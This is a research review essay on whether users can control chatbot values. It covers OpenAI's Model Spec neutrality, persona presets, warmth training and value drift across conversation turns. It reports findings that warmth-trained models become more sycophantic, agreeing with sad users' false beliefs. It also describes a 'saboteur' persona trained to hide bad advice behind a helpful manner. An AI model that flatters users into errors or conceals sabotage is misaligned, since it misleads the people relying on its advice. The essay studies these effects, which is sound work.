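OpenAI prefers ranked instructions to moral judgement on principle. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want models to pursue this on their own. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one, without an opening list of ethical questions.

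Writing the plan without comment is also a moral choice, and a doctor who has spent a career treating lung cancer might think it the wrong one. OpenAI's text contains many such choices. Under it, models should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong, but describe a range of views on euthanasia. Most readers will agree with both instructions, but, as with the 2023 guideline on controversial topics, someone had to decide which questions to treat as controversial.

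Its example about dogs is more contestable. In it, an answer says that people should generally adopt from a shelter instead of buying from a breeder. OpenAI marks this answer as a violation because its moralising tone might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder. The approved answer gives advantages of both. Someone who thinks that animal suffering counts as heavily as human suffering would not consider that answer neutral.

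OpenAI also asks models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This works well for factual questions, but on moral questions acceptance can amount to popularity. A chatbot following this rule in Britain in 1750 would have given opponents of the slave trade very little space. Another default is optimism, inspired by a history in which progress and technology have "consistently created more opportunities", an account many thoughtful people would dispute.

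OpenAI acknowledges that its approach to objectivity may be controversial, because a model may stay neutral on things that some people consider wrong. It also calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI writes that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making".

OpenAI's remaining defence is narrower but, I think, fairly good. Publishing a set of rules and letting users override many of them is different from judging every request on its merits. A rulebook reflects somebody's idea of fair play, but the referee who applies it isn't choosing the winner. Anthropic trains its model to exercise moral judgement, so it accepts more of the role OpenAI wants to avoid and must defend its idea of good character.

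So the critics are right that neutrality is a moral position, and OpenAI chose it, whether or not it chose well. This limits user control because people have to notice a default before they can override it. Someone who is tired of hearing both sides knows what to ask for, but a user who gets a balanced answer about dog breeders may never suspect that a default shaped it.

### How far models follow the written rules

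OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap with 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. They had GPT-5 Thinking grade each model's response to a short conversation on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a brief note on what compliance required in that case. They took the median of five grades and counted only a 6 or 7 as compliant.

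| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better than GPT-4o, but part of the gain is expected because OpenAI changed the rules after training the older ones. The highest score went to the model that also did the grading, which is a reason for some caution, though researchers did review every prompt and check the grading notes against sample answers that people had labelled. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests come up.

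These scores are also a limited measure of user control. In one test, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model passes if it writes one, because the ranking puts the developer's instructions above the user's. The overall percentages combine cases like this with cases in which the model should follow the user, so a model could score well and still be poor at following a user who overrides its neutrality.

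The test has fewer than three prompts for each point on average, so it gives only a rough picture of any single rule. It also uses simple, everyday scenarios and short conversations. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations, in which a model has more chances to drift from what the user first asked for.

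## Whether persona settings change more than tone

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT argues from a user's own viewpoint only if the user asks it to, and picking Friendly from the menu is only a request for friendliness. OpenAI says the setting changes only ChatGPT's style. But a persona setting could do less than that, changing little except how the model describes itself, or it could do more and change the model's advice.

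### Wording, self-description and decisions

A persona setting could change a chatbot's wording, its self-description or its decisions, but only its decisions bear directly on its values. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her sister £500 for the third time. Its wording might be "I can hear how much you love her" or "Sure, wave goodbye to another £500." Its self-description is what it writes about itself, such as the score it gives when a questionnaire asks how generous it is. Its decisions are what it recommends, refuses or judges to be right, such as whether she should lend the money.

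Wording can change while decisions stay the same, since both of those opening lines could lead to the same advice. A model can also describe itself in a new way without behaving that way. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) recalls custom instructions that told ChatGPT to use a neutral tone and imitate HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They helped a little at first. But after the writer switched to the preset then called Robot, the same instructions sometimes made ChatGPT pad its answers by announcing how plain they were, with phrases like "Here are the facts, plain and simple", so the writer deleted them.

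### What a questionnaire can show

Much research on the personality of language models uses questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and models follow persona settings well on these tests. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put a personality into the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and then had it fill in the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which gives up to 60 points each for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The prompts set each trait to low, medium or high, meaning roughly 10, 30 or 50 points.

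The model scored 52.5 on average with extraversion set to high, 34.9 at medium and 20.9 at low. Scores for the other four traits also moved in the right order, though not always by the right amount. With openness set to low, for example, the model still scored 29.

The scores also changed when the prompt described a situation. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to imagine a recent divorce, with no personality set, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Yu and colleagues then looked for effects on reasoning in another model, GPT-OSS-120b, but their account contradicts itself. In the main text, they link stressful situations such as divorce to lower reasoning scores, but in the highlighted finding they report that these situations improve reasoning. Neither version is much use as evidence that personality affects what a model can do.

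The questionnaire results are weaker evidence than they look, because the questions nearly repeat the instruction. A model told that it is very outgoing can agree that it enjoys company using little more than reading comprehension, but the prompt gives it no such hint about whether to lend £500.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-descriptions with behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They borrowed tasks from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model a moral dilemma with no agreed answer, then repeated the dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

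A prompt for an agreeable persona raised the model's agreeableness score on the questionnaire, with an estimated effect of 3.95. Its estimated effect on switching sides was 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These effects come from different measures, so their sizes aren't comparable, but only the questionnaire showed a detectable change. Even without a persona, self-descriptions were a poor guide to behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

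The largest models did somewhat better. The links ran in the expected direction 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. Current models may therefore be more consistent. The sycophancy test also measures only whether a model abandons its verdict under pressure. An agreeable persona might change the verdicts a model reaches without changing how firmly it holds them.

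Persona prompts can affect a chatbot's behaviour, but its answers to a personality questionnaire can't show whether they have. Gates Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes a study of 18 models in which prompted traits altered how a model completed certain tasks. However, one of the researchers, Serapio-García, warned in St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks".

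### Personas that change decisions

Some of the largest recorded effects come from older models told to play a person rather than adopt a tone. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas, including an engineer, a Muslim, a conservative and Fidel Castro. For comparison, they also used 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant", because any rewording of a prompt can shift answers a little. The personas produced more variation than the rewordings for every model and dataset.

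On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher when answering as an asexual person than when answering as a person with a fascist ideology. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points.

Refusals also varied by persona. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a questionnaire about social attitudes, it refused 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician. Caution about extremists might explain that difference, but it can't explain why GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse when its persona was a "black person" as when it was an "african-american person". A persona prompt can change a model's decisions without giving it anything like a coherent set of values.

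A more recent study, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025), tested ChatGPT's own settings, though not its presets. The researchers opened new accounts and supplied opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, without mentioning a party. In one version, they typed the opinions into the custom instructions, in the box for anything else ChatGPT should know about the user. In the other, they discussed the opinions with ChatGPT until it stored them in memory. They then asked GPT-4o eight questions on other subjects, and asked the same questions with no opinions supplied.

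Custom instructions changed which policies the chatbot recommended, not just how it described them. When asked for three things that would improve America, the version with Republican instructions recommended finishing border barriers where needed, supporting school choice and setting term limits for Congress. The Democratic version recommended automatic voter registration, an end to gerrymandering and investment in clean energy. When asked how to improve the world, the Republican version suggested church programmes and securing borders.

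Other answers barely differed. Both sides got similar accounts of the effects of climate change and were told that voter registration is necessary, though the Republican version stressed checking identity and the Democratic one stressed inclusion. The choice of news stories followed no political pattern.

The researchers also measured how many distinct words each pair of answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers from ChatGPT given no opinions scored 0.32 when compared with answers under the Democratic custom instructions and 0.26 when compared with those under the Republican ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu take this as support for the view that ChatGPT leans left. The evidence is weak because they compared one answer per condition for most questions and don't report how much two neutral answers differ from each other, so the 0.06 difference could easily be due to chance. The border barriers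 result is harder to attribute to chance.

The custom instructions in this experiment stated four of the user's opinions, such as "I prioritize gun rights over gun control", but did not ask for partisan answers. ChatGPT apparently inferred a view on immigration from these opinions. The study is evidence that text in the instructions box can change the substance of an answer, but the user did not choose this change.

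Memory was harder to direct. The researchers needed eight messages to get support for abortion rights into the Democratic account's memory, but ChatGPT then saved support for DEI programmes at the first mention. From the Republican account, they sent 20 messages against DEI programmes and 10 expressing concern about vaccination. ChatGPT offered counterarguments but stored neither view until the researchers told it directly to remember them. One account on each side is too few to establish a political bias in what ChatGPT stores, but users who rely on memory to convey their values may not know which ones it has saved.

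### What people notice when they move a slider

Unlike an opinion about guns, a control for warmth has no obvious political content. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 with five-position sliders for decency, engagement, profoundness, vibrancy, serviceability, subservience, neuroticism and instability. With every message, the software added the current slider positions and their definitions to the prompt. Participants had three six-turn conversations, about an overwhelming deadline, a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team at work or school. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then move one after each turn.

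Afterwards, the researchers asked which traits people had found noticeable or relevant. More than half chose engagement and serviceability after the deadline and team conversations, and more than half chose decency after the team one. Engagement came first after the nightmare conversation too, followed closely by decency and profoundness. Neuroticism and instability came last throughout. Since the question combined "noticeable" with "relevant", a low score might mean that people saw no change or that they saw one and didn't find it relevant.

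Fifteen participants, a quarter of the group, said that moving the sliders had little impact. Others noticed a large effect, including one who said that raising decency took the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful". On a five-point scale, trust also rose from 3.57 for automated systems in general before the study to 3.85 for this chatbot afterwards. But the study had no comparison group with fixed or fake sliders, and people in the Twitter feed experiments had felt more satisfied with a slider that did nothing useful.

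The study measured people's perceptions and did not test whether the chatbot's advice differed between settings. One participant said a harsh chatbot "was affecting how I see my team and my ability to lead", which suggests that tone can matter even when the advice doesn't change. Someone may act differently on the same recommendation if it is given in a contemptuous voice.

### Training a model to be warm

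The best evidence that tone can alter substance comes from an Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while keeping their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. If tone and substance were independent, this should have changed only the models' tone.

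The warm models made more errors than their originals on questions with checkable answers. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on resisting conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The gap widened when users said they were sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
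|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an emotional statement | 8.87 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 |

These figures come from the version published in *Nature* in April 2026. Its abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the average is lower. The 2025 preprint had a less cautious title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. The "can reduce" in the published title fits the evidence better than "makes".

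The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) uses the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack as an example. Most models will call this a hoax. A warmer model might instead begin by calling coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack", which is friendlier but could lead to someone's death.

Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates and, except for the smallest model, scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warmth training made the models worse at telling people the truth but left their knowledge and refusals mostly intact.

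Part of this looks like a change in values. A model that agrees with a sad person's mistake more readily than before is giving more weight to comfort relative to honesty. The extra errors on plain trivia questions may only be a loss of accuracy, since nobody's feelings were at stake.

A ChatGPT user who turns up warmth isn't training a model, however. For a closer comparison, the Oxford researchers gave three of the original models a system prompt asking for warmth. Accuracy could still fall, but the drops were smaller than in the models trained to be warm, and less consistent across models and tests. The largest drops, up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another, came when the questions contained false beliefs. OpenAI's presets might behave more like the trained models than this suggests, since the company did train its models to play the Nerdy persona.

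OpenAI says its August 2025 personalities "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy" (quoted in Business News Orange County, 2025). A preset could meet that standard and still lead the chatbot to give different advice than it does by default.

If ChatGPT's warmth control works like the Oxford prompts, OpenAI is wrong to treat tone as separate from substance. But that wouldn't give users more control over ChatGPT's values, because someone who turns up warmth for a kinder voice hasn't asked for worse medical information and probably won't notice when they get it.

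### Trained and prompted personas

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of giving a model a personality, using three small models whose weights are public and 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and sycophantic ones. They first wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model then answered prompts in character, and they trained the small model to favour those answers over its own. Finally, they had the small model generate 12,000 reflections and conversations in character and trained it on those too.

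The trained personas were more stable than personas created by a system prompt, which often reverted to the usual helpful assistant when a user told the model to stop role-playing. A judging model also rated the trained version more coherent than the prompted one in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but in only 56.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing "manner over content". In their example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama model declines in a single sentence, and they report that the trained versions all decline too. But the trained versions give different advice. The sarcastic one points to legal supplements, while the protective one recommends seeing a doctor.

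The study gives only mixed support to the Oxford result. Under the loving persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, but Llama's hardly changed and Gemma's rose from 43.9% to 46.6%. Qwen's score also fell to 47.9% under a persona designed to tell people hard truths, so warmth can't be the whole explanation.

One persona, a saboteur that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner, was meant to change the content of answers. It lowered all three models' TruthfulQA scores by 8 to 19 points, so training can change what a model advises when the persona is defined by the advice it gives.

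### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have compared ChatGPT's presets on moral or political questions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with several voices, calls the question of how different personas might reduce problems such as political bias and sycophancy "understudied". *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close by using a moral questionnaire with 100 personas. But one persona is a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, which is a character rather than a tone, and the questionnaire records only how a model describes itself.

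A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers would put the same questions to the same model under the default and all six presets, using new accounts with memory off and custom instructions empty. They would need to use ChatGPT itself, because a prompt that imitates Friendly would miss any training behind the preset. The questions should require a decision, and would include dilemmas like the sister's loan, political questions on which the default is to present both sides, requests close to the line where the model refuses, and questions from an upset user who has a fact wrong.

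The researchers should write down their predictions first. *OpenAI Upgrades GPT-5 With Warmer Tone, Faster Reasoning, and Custom Personality Options* (Stark, 2025) reproduces the menu's short descriptions, including "Warm and chatty" for Friendly and "Sharp and skeptical" for Cynical. If these traits affect the advice, the chatbot should advise the woman to lend the money more often when set to Friendly than when set to Cynical.

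A single answer from each preset would not show whether the presets differ, because the same preset can give different answers. Suppose the default recommends lending in half of its answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% under Friendly, the researchers would need about 390 answers from each of the two presets, and more to allow for comparing several presets.

The people judging the answers shouldn't know which preset produced them, but a joke about waving goodbye to £500 would reveal the Cynical preset. Another model could first rewrite every answer in the same flat style. The Oxford results suggest that restyling may alter content, so somebody would have to check a sample of the rewrites against the originals. The judges would then record only what each answer recommended, what it warned about and whether it refused.

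The test also needs a condition that should change the model's recommendation, such as the default personality with a custom instruction to put family loyalty ahead of money. If this instruction changed the recommendation and the presets did not, that would be strong evidence that the presets change only tone. If neither changed it, the questions might be too easy, or the model's baseline leaning might be too strong for either kind of setting to shift.

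If the Friendly preset did make the chatbot favour the loan, OpenAI's claim that presets change only style would be false. The woman still couldn't use the menu to choose which advice she got, because it doesn't show that Friendly has this effect.

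## Which values prevail when user and model disagree

A user who wants advice based on particular values has to ask for it in words, and the request may go against the model's baseline leaning. For example, someone might write in the instructions box that a steady income matters more to them than independence, then ask whether to leave a secure job. If the model tends to favour independence, the user's text conflicts with the model's training. The most direct evidence on which prevails comes from *Model vs. User*, an October 2026 study by Enrico Liscio and colleagues at Delft University of Technology.

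### Ten turns of disagreement

The Delft researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with conflicting ones on opposite sides. They studied the conflict between self-direction (living by one's own choices) and security, and the conflict between universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power (status and control). They treated both sides of each conflict as legitimate, whereas in most research on steering, one direction, such as safety, is plainly better.

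They wrote five scenarios for each conflict. In the first set, a user might be deciding whether to leave a stable job for freer work, or whether to plan a trip in detail. In the second, a user might be deciding whether to share useful information with competing teams, or whether to approve a development that worries local residents.

Each conversation lasted ten turns. One of three open models played the assistant: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B, where the last number gives the model's size in billions of weights. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, played the user. The researchers wrote the user's first message and kept it the same in every version of a scenario. After that, the simulated user pushed for one value, pushed for the other, or took no side.

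The researchers also steered the assistant in four ways, two of which used text. In the simpler one, they used a system prompt to tell the assistant which value to favour. In the other, a separate model checked each answer and added a reminder if the assistant had drifted from the target value. The other two methods altered the assistant's internal activity. The researchers calculated the average difference in this activity between texts expressing one value and texts expressing its opposite, then added that difference while the assistant was writing. One method added a fixed amount, and the other added more when the assistant was further from the target. ChatGPT users can't alter its internal activity, so the results for the text methods matter more here.

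To follow the assistant's values from turn to turn, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly it is expressing each value. They standardised the readings so that they could compare one value with another, and then took the difference:

A_t = (reading for value *a* at turn *t*) − (reading for value *b* at turn *t*)

Here *a* is the value the models favoured when nobody steered them, and *b* is its opposite. A score above zero means the assistant leans towards *a*. The average over all ten turns shows which value prevailed overall. Net drift, A_10 minus A_1, shows how far the assistant moved between the first turn and the last.

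At baseline, all three models favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. One published conversation, in which nobody pushed either way, illustrates such a leaning. Llama 3.1 70B began with balanced advice about leaving a stable job, and scored 0.02. By the seventh turn, the user was wondering whether they were just bored and romanticising the struggle. The model replied that they seemed genuinely unfulfilled, and its score reached 1.38. In the last turn, the user worried about having an empty bank account, and the score fell to −0.22.

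### The leaning usually wins

A user pushing alone usually moved the assistant toward the user's position. When the simulated user argued for power, the average score crossed to the power side. When it argued for security, the score moved toward security but stayed on the self-direction side, where the baseline leaning was stronger. The user therefore influenced both conflicts but decided the outcome of only one. Some of this movement may be the assistant simply agreeing with whoever is talking.

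The researchers then steered the models toward one side of a conflict while the user argued for the other. Three models, two conflicts, four methods and two ways of assigning the sides gave 48 cases. In 39 of them, the average score fell on the side of the model's baseline leaning, and it made little difference whether the user or the steering pushed toward that side. Neither a system prompt nor a persistent user could reliably overcome the leaning.

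The figure of 39 slightly overstates how resistant the models were to change. A side won if the average score was on its side of zero. The models started on the positive side, so a user could move the assistant a long way and still lose. The position of zero also depends on the texts the researchers used to train the probe, so a neutral person wouldn't necessarily call advice that scored zero balanced.

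Most ChatGPT users with custom instructions are in a different position from either side in those 48 cases. Their instruction reaches the model before the conversation begins, much as a system prompt does, and they then argue in the same direction as the instruction. The closest match in the Delft experiment is the condition where the system prompt and the user both pushed against the baseline leaning. The table gives the net drift in that condition. Positive numbers mean the assistant drifted back towards its leaning.

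| Assistant | Both pushing for power | Both pushing for security |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In five of the six cases the assistant drifted back, even though nobody in the conversation was arguing for the value it drifted towards. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it was favouring universalism again. Automatic reminders kept it favouring power throughout, but they did no better than the plain system prompt in the conflict over security.

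A user who wants to put a steady income first could write a clear instruction, argue for it consistently and get the advice they asked for, but still find the model praising independence by the end of the conversation.

### How an early success can mislead

The clearest example of fading comes from Qwen3-14B. A system prompt told it to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. The model's score was 2.10 on the first turn, then fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second and stayed in that range until the end. The average was still positive, so this counts as a win for the system prompt, but the first answer alone contributed 0.21 to that average. Anyone who tested only the first answer would have thought the prompt's influence was very strong.

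Some of that fall was unrelated to the prompt wearing off. Across these scenarios, Qwen's score fell by 0.87 with no steering prompt and no pressure from the user, by 1.18 when only the user pushed for security, and by 1.96 with both the prompt and the pressure. The opening question seems to bring out a strong answer from Qwen in every condition. The other models were steadier. With both the prompt and the pressure, Llama 3.1 70B declined slowly from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

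An instruction can also lose its effect when nobody opposes it. *VALUEFLOW* tested this by telling Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B once, at the start, to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, and then asking 100 questions in a row. It repeated this 50 times for each instruction, shuffling the questions. Under both instructions, the answers gradually drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the model had been told to reject benevolence. The test covered one value and two models, but its conversations were ten times as long as the Delft ones.

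In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found that more than half of their simulated people did not express their assigned values even at the start of a conversation, while only 2–7% drifted away later. They created about 1,200 of these personas, with values taken from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Gemma model played the personas in around 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement and remote work. Removing details such as age and religion helped some of the models.

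These results contradict the Delft ones less than they seem to. Atif and colleagues described each persona's values as high, medium or low on two broad scales, such as traditional versus secular, which is much less specific than "favour security". Each new conversation also included a summary of the persona's earlier ones, which may have limited drift. So a model may adopt clearly stated values and later drift from them, but never adopt vaguely stated ones.

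Access to a model's internal activity wouldn't have solved the problem. In the Delft experiment, steering through that activity kept to the intended direction more reliably than prompting did, but it often ruined the writing. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards security while the user also pushed for it, the model's coherence score fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28.5. In one conversation, Llama 3.1 70B repeated "lack of" until it reached its length limit. *VALUEFLOW* also tested steering through internal activity, on Qwen3-32B, and found that it gave only limited control.

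The Delft study has serious limits. Its assistants are small and old compared with the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The probe is only moderately accurate, with a correlation of about 0.65 between its readings and the labels on its test texts. For power the correlation is between 0.24 and 0.30, so the results for that value are especially uncertain. The researchers did not check the probe's readings of conversations against human judgement. No people took part, and a real user might be more persuasive than Gemma or might give up after two turns.

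### Where the leaning comes from

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traces this persistent leaning to a particular stage of post-training. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference optimisation follows, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The researchers put small Llama and Qwen models through both stages, stopping regularly to ask them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

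The sample answers made a large difference. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic exercises, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Developers generally use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their opinions.

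Preference optimisation changed the model's values much less, because the two answers in a typical pair differ more in style than in values. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, another common method moved the model a long way in the direction it already favoured, but only partway in the other direction. Developers can therefore struggle to reverse a leaning from earlier training, even with more training, and users can only try to do so with a few sentences of instructions.

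*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt could override a trained tendency. The researchers trained two versions of each of four models, which had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Using labels from the Myers-Briggs personality test, they trained a "Thinking" version to favour logic and consistency and a "Feeling" version to favour empathy and personal values. They then prompted each version to behave like its opposite and gave it tasks such as choosing between lotteries, interpreting indirect replies and responding to travel proposals.

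In 102 of 138 comparisons, or 74%, the trained tendency still shifted the model's choices in the same direction as before. On a personality questionnaire, by contrast, the opposing prompt overrode the trained tendency. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose the Feeling answer 82.6% of the time, but only 10.9% once the prompt told it to prefer Thinking. Han and colleagues found a similar gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave when given persona prompts.

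But Liu and colleagues defined persistence loosely. They counted a tendency as persisting unless the prompt reversed it, so they included tendencies that became much weaker and cases with no change at all. In at least two dozen of the 102 cases, the training, or the training and the prompt together, left the choices exactly as they were. Without those cases, the share that persisted is about two-thirds.

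In one of their own examples, a prompt removed most of the difference that training had made to a model's choices. The model had to choose between two machines, one of which it had seen tried only once. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time and the Feeling version 31.3%, a gap of 43 percentage points. When both had the Thinking prompt, the trained tendency survived, but the gap shrank to 12.3 points.

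*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why prompts don't work better. The paper compares three models before and after their developers' post-training, on tasks where examples in the prompt must override a model's default predictions. In one task, the model is given a person's answers to some questions from the World Values Survey and predicts that person's next answer. Across all the tasks, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. It did not cause similar losses on tests of general ability.

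On the values survey itself, accuracy fell only slightly, by between about half a point and two points. Confidence changed more, and the post-trained versions of two of the models were much more confident in their wrong predictions. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models very strong expectations that examples can't easily override, but they did not test this. Their study is also about learning from examples. Following a direct instruction is a different skill, which post-training is meant to improve.

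### Newer models follow instructions better

The best evidence that the user's values prevail comes from direct instructions to more capable models. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to prioritise each of ten values in turn. The chosen value rose to first place in all 20 cases, including power and hedonism, which the models had initially ranked low. They also gave ten models the viewpoint of someone for or against each value. Six of the models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, shifted in the intended direction on all ten values, and the least responsive did so on seven.

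*Geometry of Values* (2026) reports similar but less consistent results. Without instructions about which value to prefer, GPT-5-mini chose justice over autonomy in about 70% of dilemmas. It could reverse this order when instructed, though less well in Hindi than in other languages. In one comparison, telling it to put honesty above justice reduced how often it did so from 64.5% to 61.8%. Two very small Llama models chose almost at random and often picked the first option, so results from models of that size are weak evidence about ChatGPT.

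The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to steer. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), larger models responded better to a persona description. But *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models of different sizes from the same family behaved alike. Gemma 3 27B was easy to steer towards government power or individual rights in every language, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some. How a company trains its models may matter as much as their size.

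*VALUEFLOW* supports the same conclusion. Of its ten models, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 moved furthest, GPT-4.1 and three others moved moderately, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 moved least. In one test, the researchers told the models to answer as a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and asked whether this person would give their savings to charity or keep them for a luxury. Grok-4 kept the money, Phi-4 proposed splitting it, and Claude declined to play the part. Qwen3-32B gave it all to charity, partly because, it said, the people it cared about would disapprove of selfishness.

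Few users will want a chatbot that despises their family, so Claude's resistance here hardly limits them. The models generally adopted a value more readily than they rejected one. For example, they readily gave pleasure more weight but resisted giving it less. The weight they gave conformity hardly changed in either direction. A user who asks a model to pay more attention to security is therefore more likely to succeed than one who asks it to stop caring about fairness.

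These results are good evidence that a plain instruction can change a newer model's priorities, even when the model leans the other way, but much weaker evidence that the change will last. Outsiders can't repeat the Delft experiment on ChatGPT to check whether it lasts, because the probe reads a model's internal activity and OpenAI doesn't give the public access to that. They would have to judge the advice from the text alone.

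### Steering with text alone

Users can't apply the most reliable methods of strengthening an instruction themselves. *Spectrum Tuning* describes a retraining method that usually matched, and sometimes improved on, the flexibility models had before post-training, but only OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* describes a way to amplify a system prompt as the model chooses each word, so that a single sentence about a persona could be as effective as several examples. OpenAI could offer this as a slider, but users can't add it themselves.

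Some wordings should work better than others. The user with the job offer will probably do better to name the value they want and say what it outranks, as in "put a steady income first when it conflicts with my independence", than to describe themselves as a cautious person. The first approach is closer to the instructions that worked on GPT-5.2. It also promotes a value, and the *VALUEFLOW* models were easier to steer towards a value than away from one. When the researchers gave those models five values to balance at once, the one marked as strongly positive dominated, so one clear priority may be more effective than a long list of principles.

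Hints about a user's values have a weaker effect on a model than explicit instructions. *VALUEFLOW* also tested models that had to infer a user's values from a few things the user had supposedly said or agreed with, which is roughly how a chatbot's memory works. The models still shifted, but the largest shifts were smaller than with explicit instructions. Adding a couple of examples to an explicit instruction can help, though. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the first few examples brought most of the benefit for broad targets, while extra examples could make the results worse for very specific ones.

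Repeating the instruction during a long conversation is sensible, although the Delft results for reminders were mixed. Starting a new conversation is probably better, since an instruction tends to have the most effect near the beginning. Both are easy for someone who knows that the advice has drifted.

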